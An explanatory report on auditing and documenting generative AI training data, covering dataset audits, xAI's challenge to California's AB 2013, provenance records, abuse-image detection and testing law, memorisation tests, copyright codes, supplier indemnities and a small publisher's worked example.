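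In the researchers' test, a lower score should mean that a text was in the training data. When the developer had paraphrased the conversations before training, the clinic's data scored 0.411 and the ChatGPT data 0.115, so the test supported the cover story. They attribute this to synthetic text being simpler and therefore easier to predict, whether or not a model has trained on it. Badly matched controls cause the same kind of error in measurements of memorisation.

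Their alternative compares whole collections instead of single texts. The auditor gets the model to generate many samples, using its own earlier outputs as prompts so that the auditor's wording does not influence them. Software then measures how closely the samples resemble the clinic's data in both meaning and choice of words, and a statistical test determines whether the resemblance is too strong for a model that never used the data. Paraphrasing removes exact matches, but a model that is still useful for the same task tends to keep the data's typical subjects and vocabulary. Huang and colleagues measure success by the auditor's advantage:

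$$\text{advantage} = \left|P(\text{accuse} \mid \text{used}) - P(\text{accuse} \mid \text{not used})\right|$$

An auditor who accused 90% of guilty developers and 10% of innocent ones would have an advantage of 0.8, and one who guessed would have an advantage of zero. Huang and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed earlier ones on medical and legal data. It also worked when the developer paraphrased the data, or trained one model on it and used that model to train a second.

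This could help a clinic that suspects a particular company of taking its records. It would help much less in checking a summary like the one for Grok, because the experiments concern fine-tuning on one specialised collection, which leaves a much clearer trace than one source among trillions of pretraining tokens. The auditor also needs a sample of the suspected data, and a close match might come from a different dataset with the same origin, such as another collection of the clinic's conversations.

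Huang and colleagues found that the same fingerprints can also help an attacker extract private data from a model.

Shen and colleagues suggest more research on methods that require preparation before training. A data owner could plant unique passages, called canaries, and later test a model for traces of them. A developer could also commit to a dataset cryptographically and then prove that every training step used only that data. Such proofs would not show that the developer had the right to use the data, and they still require a great deal of computation for large models. For now, checking a summary for omissions generally requires access to the developer's records. Even court-ordered disclosure can be incomplete, and a judge suspected that Meta's list of nine magazine issues was.

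### The case for disclosure, and xAI's case against it

Even vague disclosures are more useful than none. The summaries for Grok publicly state that the company trains on X images and on the outputs of an earlier Grok model. If evidence from a lawsuit or a former employee later contradicts a published statement, a regulator can pursue that specific falsehood. Fuller disclosure is more useful still, as the audits of LAION-5B showed.

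In December 2025, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013 against it. One of three arguments in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) is that the sources and sizes of xAI's datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are trade secrets. If rivals knew that a company had gathered court opinions from an unusual website, for example, they could use it too. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and xAI argues that forcing it to publish a trade secret destroys that property.

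CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by a policy group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. This objection does not fully answer xAI's argument, because a particular selection of public material can be a trade secret even if each item belongs to someone else. A more serious problem for xAI is that it says the summary it has already posted reveals no trade secrets. If that summary is enough to comply, the law has taken nothing from the company, though xAI fears that California will demand more.

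xAI also argues that the law violates its freedom of speech by forcing it to publish information it would rather withhold. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would need a compelling reason and a law closely tailored to it. In xAI's view, the summaries do not even help consumers, who care how well a model performs and not what it trained on. This overlooks the journalists and researchers who can interpret the summaries for them.

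Finally, xAI calls the law unconstitutionally vague. AB 2013 does not define "dataset", and xAI says it cannot tell whether a summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. Extracts published by The Volokh Conspiracy show that he considered the summaries commercial speech, which states can regulate more easily. He therefore applied an intermediate test, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about training data. On vagueness, he noted that the law lists what a summary must contain and that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint.

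Bernal ruled for California but saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free speech claim, since evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers. xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, partly because it relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

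xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports its argument that California had offered only "consumer curiosity" as a reason for the law, which is not enough. California replied that the summaries help people compare products and that xAI had not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. AI researchers supported the state in a brief quoted in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), warning that undisclosed data can conceal personal information and "copyrighted or illegal material".

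Popular AI reported that at the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. It is considering only whether to block enforcement against xAI while the lawsuit continues. Meanwhile, developers must keep publishing their summaries.

American courts apply a lenient test to laws that require companies to state facts about their products. xAI wants the court to limit that test mainly to rules against misleading advertising. LawAI, a legal research group, warns that accepting this argument would also call into question AI transparency requirements in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and could do the same to disclosure rules in other fields, such as finance.

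## What developers and deployers can do

A developer can disclose, search or remove only the material it can identify, so the first useful step is to record where each item came from. The developer can then choose better-documented sources, remove duplicates and known abuse images, and test the model before release. A deployer receives the model after these steps and has to manage it without being able to inspect its training data.

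### A record for every source

A record made at the time of download can preserve facts that may be impossible to recover later. For a stock photograph like Robert Kneschke's, it might contain the following:

| Field | Entry | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Image address, surrounding page, photographer and agency if named | Finding other items from the same source |
| Date | Time of download | Establishing which terms applied |
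| Terms | Licence, and saved copies of the site's robots.txt and terms of service | Settling disputes about opt-outs |
| Fingerprints | One exact and one perceptual | Detecting replaced files and finding copies |
| Changes | Resized, alt text replaced with a generated caption | Linking the training copy to the original |
| Use | Corpus versions and models that included it | Working out which models a complaint affects |

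Developers can use existing formats to document their datasets. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, with questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance. In 2024 the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published a standard with fields for a dataset's source, provenance and permitted use. Both formats describe whole datasets, so a developer who wants to remove one photographer's pictures also needs entries for individual items.

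Storing records about training data is cheap. At 500 bytes per item, records for all 5.85 billion entries in LAION-5B would take up about 2.9 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Finding out who holds the rights takes far more work, but the Data Provenance Initiative's audit showed that much of the missing information exists. MIT Sloan's *Bringing transparency to the data used to train artificial intelligence* describes a tool the group released that filters popular fine-tuning datasets by licence and produces a "provenance card" summarising each dataset's origins.

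The evidence that records reduce harm is indirect. LAION could clean its dataset because it had an index of web addresses. Child-protection staff could do little with Amazon's reports because the reports did not include sources. Records do not stop a developer from using material it knows to be pirated, as Anthropic did. They can also be used as evidence against the developer, which gives it a reason not to keep them.

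### Openly licensed text

Developers can avoid many disputes about permission by training on text that is licensed for anyone to use or whose copyright has expired. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, old books and government documents. They trained two language models on it, each with seven billion weights, using one trillion tokens for the first and two trillion for the second.

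The Common Pile models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computation but on unlicensed text. This is good evidence that a developer can build a useful small model from open text, but weaker evidence about leading models. Both Llama models date from 2023, and Alibaba trained its similarly sized 2025 model, Qwen3, on about 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as the larger Common Pile run. Training for that long on a smaller corpus requires repeating the text, which makes the model more likely to memorise it.

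Open licences also leave some legal risk. Many require users to credit the author, which a model does not do when it reproduces a passage. The person who attached the licence may not own everything in the work, as with the photographs used for CommonCanvas. An openly licensed corpus still needs filtering for harmful content.

### Duplicates and known abuse images

Removing duplicates from training data reduces memorisation. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Katherine Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised text about ten times less often. The models also needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy, which can partly offset the expense of deduplication.

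Exact matching takes the least computation but misses altered copies, and models can learn a passage from near-duplicates. Looser matching finds more near-duplicates but may also delete texts that only share a standard form, such as contracts. Neither method will remove every quotation from a famous novel. A developer should also keep the addresses of the copies it deletes, because an owner may complain about any of them.

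Developers can detect known images of child sexual abuse by matching image fingerprints against lists kept by child-protection bodies. Ideally, they would use several lists, since each misses images that others include. The Internet Watch Foundation offers small businesses a matching tool, described in its *Image Intercept*. Developers can use a classifier to detect images that are not on any list. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the release of such a classifier on 16 November 2026, along with practical guidance for developers.

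Most of the work comes after a match is found. Someone legally allowed to view the image has to confirm the match, and the developer has to report the image and its source. Removing abuse images from the training data spares victims another use of their pictures and keeps the model from memorising them. The model may still combine lawful material into new abuse images, so developers also need to test it after training.

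### Permission to test for abuse imagery

The obvious way to test whether a model will generate child sexual abuse images is to ask it for one. If the model complies, the tester has created illegal material. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) states that this criminal liability had prevented developers from testing their models. A UK government memorandum adds that without tests, developers cannot tell when safeguards fail.

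Leaving a model untested is also risky. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that providing a generative model can expose developers, researchers and company representatives to legal risk over what users make with it. One of the authors is a prosecutor at Bavaria's cybercrime office.

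Since 29 June 2026, Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has given the government the power to create a legal defence for testers it authorises. Testers cannot rely on this defence until the government has made regulations and authorised them individually. The government can also charge fees, attach conditions and make breaking them a crime. In its 2025 announcement, it named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers, and promised a group of experts to help prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

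The defence can cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, as well as abuse images of children (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). An authorised tester could therefore check whether a generator edits photographs of adults to make them appear undressed, as Grok did.

The same act criminalises making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for generating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years, but this part of the act is not yet in force. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet says the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. But to find out how easily others could misuse its open-weight model, a developer may have to fine-tune a copy for abuse itself. Parliament evidently foresaw this, because the new offence is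 one of those for which the government can create a testing defence.

The law permits tests but does not require them. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

Stanford researchers have urged the US Congress to protect companies that test their models, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks states for similar protection for good-faith efforts to prevent abuse imagery. An October 2025 Senate bill would protect companies that follow new guidelines on removing abuse images from training data, according to Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*.

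Developers without permission can test models indirectly. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes a technique from July 2026 that tests a model for harmful capabilities without generating any images. The technique suits open-weight models, which people can adapt for abuse, but it cannot show whether a commercial product's output filter works because it produces no images for the filter to check.

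Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) warns that a rise in harmful outputs found in testing may only reflect more testing or better detection. Developers comparing two versions of a model should therefore give both the same prompts, judge the results the same way and report the number of attempts.

### Tests for memorised text before release

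A developer has its model's weights and training corpus, so before release it can check for memorised works more thoroughly than any outsider can. It can start with the works that occur most often in the corpus and works by people who have complained. It can use recent works that the model was not trained on as controls.

Such tests are affordable for a large developer. A novel of 100,000 words has about 570,000 characters. Testing a 100-token passage every ten characters means running about 5.7 million tokens through the model, or 57 billion for 10,000 novels. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as testing. For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, the tests would therefore add

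$$\frac{57 \text{ billion}}{3 \times 15 \text{ trillion}} \approx 0.13\%$$

to the computation used in pretraining. Testing every 100 characters would cut this to about 0.013%.

The measurements on open-weight models are strong evidence that these tests find memorised text, at least in books, but they don't show what a developer should do about it. A developer can filter outputs that match a memorised novel, but only while it keeps the model's weights private. Deleting extra copies of the novel from the training data helps only models trained afterwards. There is also no agreed limit on how much memorisation is acceptable in a released model, so a developer has to set its own, preferably before it sees the test results.

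### Complaints, removal and retraining

Some problems will come to light only when an owner or a victim complains. The developer needs an address for complaints, staff who can act on them, and records that let them find the item. They can then respond in stages:

1. Block the output, which may take hours.
2. Use the fingerprints to find copies and near-copies in the corpus.
3. Remove them all and mark them so that the next crawl does not bring them back.
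4. Test whether the current model can still reproduce the item, and try unlearning if it can.
5. Retrain the model without the item if nothing else is good enough.

The early steps are cheap but leave the model's weights unchanged, and unlearning is hard to verify. Retraining removes the influence of all the harmful or infringing data the developer found, but it is by far the most expensive step.

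Regulators can order a company to delete a model because of the data it was trained on. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face recognition models it had built from users' photographs. Replacing a large generative model today would cost much more. Even under such an order, the developer of an open-weight model could not delete every downloaded copy, so it has more reason to test the model before release.

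### What the Code of Practice and the NIST profile ask for

Several of these measures appear in a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter*, which Peukert and Castets-Renard drew up in 2025 as leaders of the responsible working group, contains five commitments. Signatories promise to:

- adopt a copyright policy and keep it up to date;
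- respect paywalls and other access controls when they crawl the web, and leave out recognised piracy sites;
- obey robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable opt-outs;
- take proportionate technical measures against infringing outputs, and prohibit infringing use in their terms;
- name a contact for copyright owners and handle their complaints.

These promises have gaps. NEMO's *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*, a summary by a network of European museums, points out that the duty to respect opt-outs other than robots.txt depends on future standards or agreements. The ban on piracy sites applies to infringement on a "commercial scale" and depends on an official list. The commitments on access and opt-outs concern crawling by a signatory or on its behalf, so they offer less protection when a developer downloads a collection that someone else has already compiled,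 such as LAION-5B.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list also includes Black Forest Labs and Bria AI, which specialise in image generation, but not Midjourney or Stability AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show that it complies with copyright rules in some other way. Meta said it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission warns that its current list of 21, which is shorter than the 26 Euronews reported, may not be up to date.

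A deployer can see from a signature that a developer has made these promises, but not whether it has kept them. Signing also does not protect anyone from a copyright lawsuit, since national courts still decide those cases.

NIST, the US standards agency, published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 as a supplement to its general framework for managing AI risks. It is voluntary and has no signatories. It describes 12 risks, including infringement, leaks of personal data, abusive imagery and components from outside suppliers, and suggests more than 200 actions to manage them.

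The profile's suggestions for developers include documenting the origin and history of training data, as far as trade secrets allow, and checking the data for infringing, private or abusive material. Its suggestions for deployers include vetting suppliers, covering content rights and provenance in contracts, monitoring systems in use and planning for incidents. The profile sets no error rates or deadlines, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence that a product is safe.

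### Questions for the supplier and limits on use

A deployer's best opportunity to get answers is before it signs a contract. The following questions are useful even if the supplier will not disclose its corpus:

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| Where did the training data come from? | Named sources or sellers, and the opt-outs respected |
| Did other models produce any of it? | The names of those models and what is known about their data |
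| How did you check for abuse images? | Whose fingerprint lists, which classifier, and who reviewed the matches |
| Can the model reproduce training items? | Test results for exact and near copies, with controls |
| How often do the filters fail? | Error rates for requests like the deployer's |
| Do you train on our prompts and uploads? | A clear default and a way to refuse |
| What happens after a complaint? | A contact, a deadline and a promise to notify customers |

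Even a supplier that advertises clean data may have trained its model on the output of other models. Adobe promoted its Firefly image generator as safe for commercial use because it had trained Firefly mainly on licensed stock pictures. Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that about 5% of the training images came from AI generators, including Midjourney.

Small customers may get only a link to a public summary, and they cannot check most answers. Still, asking takes little effort, and a written answer gives the deployer a record to rely on if the answer later proves false.

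Limits on use are more dependable because the deployer controls them. A deployer can forbid staff or customers to upload pictures of strangers, name living artists or request well-known characters, and can keep generated pictures private until someone approves them. Grok's sexualised pictures became much less common after X restricted the tool, which is fairly good evidence for such limits. Requests for some kinds of revealing clothing still worked, however, so a deployer that serves the public should test its limits with indirect requests as well as direct ones.

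### Checking outputs and tracing code

A human reviewer can spot a watermark, a famous character or a picture that sexualises someone, but is unlikely to recognise a copy of an obscure photographer's work. A reverse image search may find the original, but only if the search engine has indexed it and the copy is close enough. For text, a deployer can search for distinctive phrases or use plagiarism software, with similar limits.

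Software that compares the meaning or appearance of pictures can find looser resemblances, but it also raises more false alarms. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews technical protections for image and video generators and lists the lack of standardised evaluation as an open problem. Suppliers' success rates are therefore hard to compare. Most of the methods were designed for diffusion models, and there is much less research on models that generate pictures token by token.

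Generated computer code is easier to trace if the training data is available. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo et al., 2026) combines two search methods. A small neural network turns the generated code into a list of numbers and finds the 100 stored snippets with the most similar numbers. A slower method called Winnowing then ranks those 100.

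Winnowing first removes comments and spaces. It cuts the remaining code into overlapping runs of five characters, converts each run into a number, and keeps the smallest number from every four in a row. The numbers it keeps are the code's fingerprints. Any two pieces of code that share at least eight consecutive characters will therefore share a fingerprint. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of fingerprints from two pieces of code, their similarity is

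$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the generated code has 30 fingerprints, a stored snippet has 40 and they share 20, the similarity is 20/50, or 0.4.

Comparing the generated code with every snippet in a corpus of billions would take too long. The first stage's running time grows only with the logarithm of the corpus size. Expanding the corpus from 100,000 snippets to a billion would multiply the work of a full comparison by 10,000, but the logarithm by only 1.8.

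Gurioli and colleagues searched 100,000 snippets for the sources of fragments in which some names had been changed. The combined method ranked the true source about as well as Winnowing alone for 30-token fragments, and up to 5.4% better for fragments of 60 tokens or more.

These tests were easier than real use in some ways. The researchers cut the fragments from stored files, so each one had a true source, but model-written code may have none. Their renaming was mild, since each frequently used word had only a 20% chance of being replaced. The method can also return a similar snippet that the model never copied, and Gurioli and colleagues state that the method does not establish memorisation. For a deployer, a match is a reason to look up the snippet's licence before using the code. A supplier that keeps its corpus secret would have to run the search itself.

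### Copyright indemnities

Many suppliers promise to defend paying business customers against infringement claims and pay any resulting damages or settlements. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI introduced such indemnities in 2023. People who use a free version or run an open-weight model themselves usually have no such protection.

Google distinguishes between claims about the data it used for training and claims about what its models generate. A deployer that publishes pictures mainly needs the second kind of cover, which has more conditions. OpenAI's 2024 terms for customers who build on its models excluded claims about outputs in several situations:

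| Exclusion | How a careless deployer could lose cover |
|---|---|
| The customer knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe | An employee asks for a named cartoon character |
| The customer disabled or ignored filters, citations or safety features | A developer turns off a filter that slows down the product |
| The customer changed the output or combined it with other products | A designer retouches the picture |
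| The customer had no right to use the input | An employee uploads someone else's photograph |
| The claim concerns trademarks and use in trade | A generated advertisement contains a logo |

Other suppliers' terms have been similar. Google has excluded outputs that customers intentionally used to infringe, or kept using after receiving notice of a claim. Microsoft has required customers who build their own products on its hosted OpenAI models to add specified safeguards and keep evidence of testing. Suppliers revise these terms, so a deployer should read the current version and save a copy with each project.

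An indemnity moves some of the cost of infringement to the supplier but does not make infringement less likely. It may have a financial cap, may not pay for withdrawn products or lost sales, and is worth little if the supplier goes bankrupt. A copyright indemnity does not normally cover defamation, privacy claims or sexual images of real people.

### Logs, takedown and insurance

A deployer should keep a log of the prompt, any uploaded file, the output, the model version, the date and the name of the person who approved publication. If someone complains, the log can show whether an ordinary prompt produced the output or an employee asked for a copy, which matters for both the indemnity and who is responsible. Logs of customers' requests contain personal data, so the deployer has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

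Anyone who hosts users' pictures also needs a way to remove them quickly, and in some countries the law sets a deadline for removing intimate images. Fast removal limits how far a picture spreads, but it cannot remove copies that other people have saved. IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reported in November 2026 that the British regulator was extending hash matching, a detection method, to more sites, including pornography services.

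Insurance can cover some of the remaining cost, but a deployer's existing policy may not. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses from the insurance data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A publisher's media liability policy may be more suitable if the insurer confirms in writing that it covers generated material.

### A small publisher adopts an image generator

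Suppose a publisher with eight employees brings out 40 illustrated books a year. It needs 40 covers and 160 interior illustrations, and wants to use an image generator whose maker describes the training data only as "public and licensed data".

The publisher first has to decide whether to use this image generator at all. One trained on licensed pictures would reduce the risk, but the editors prefer this one's style. They choose the business subscription over the free version because it includes an indemnity and a promise not to train on customers' uploads. The vendor would now share the cost of a claim, but the publisher still knows almost nothing about the training data.

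Next, it bars staff from naming living artists, characters or brands in prompts and from uploading photographs of people without their written consent. Staff must also leave all the supplier's filters on. These rules prevent the most obvious copies and most sexual misuse. The model can still draw Harry Potter when an editor asks for a boy with round glasses and a wand, or reproduce a training photograph that nobody mentioned.

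An editor then checks every picture for watermarks, logos and familiar characters, and runs a reverse image search. To see what this achieves, suppose that one generated picture in 1,000 is a close copy of someone's work, and that the check catches 70% of these copies. Both numbers are invented, because the supplier has published neither. The chance of printing at least one close copy in a year falls from about 18% to

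$$1 - (1 - 0.0003)^{200} \approx 5.8\%$$

If each check takes five minutes, the year's 200 pictures take about 17 hours, plus the time spent on rejected candidates.

The publisher could also commission human artists for its 40 covers and use the generator only for the 160 inside pictures. With the same assumptions, the chance of printing a close copy would fall only to about 4.7%. But online shops show the cover to everyone, so a photographer is far more likely to notice a copy on a cover than inside a book. The publisher decides that the artists are worth their fees.

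The designer needs to crop the pictures, adjust their colours and place text over them. If the contract excludes altered outputs, this routine work could void the indemnity for nearly every page. The publisher asks the supplier to confirm in writing that ordinary layout work won't void the indemnity. If the supplier refuses, the publisher should treat the indemnity as worthless for these books and insure itself instead. In either case, the publisher saves each original file with its prompt and date.

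A year later, a photographer writes that a picture in one of the books copies hers. The publisher takes the e-book off sale the same day, pauses shipments of the printed book, and notifies the supplier and the insurer before it responds to the copying claim. Selling more copies could increase the damages and end the insurance cover. Replacing the picture in the e-book takes an hour. Reprinting 3,000 copies at £2 each would cost £6,000, which the indemnity may not cover.

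The log shows that the editor asked for "a lighthouse in a storm" and named no photographer. That helps show good faith, but in many countries an honest mistake has more effect on how much a publisher owes than on whether it infringed. The publisher cannot check for itself whether the photograph was in the training data. It can ask the supplier, whose answer will depend on the records it kept when it collected the data.
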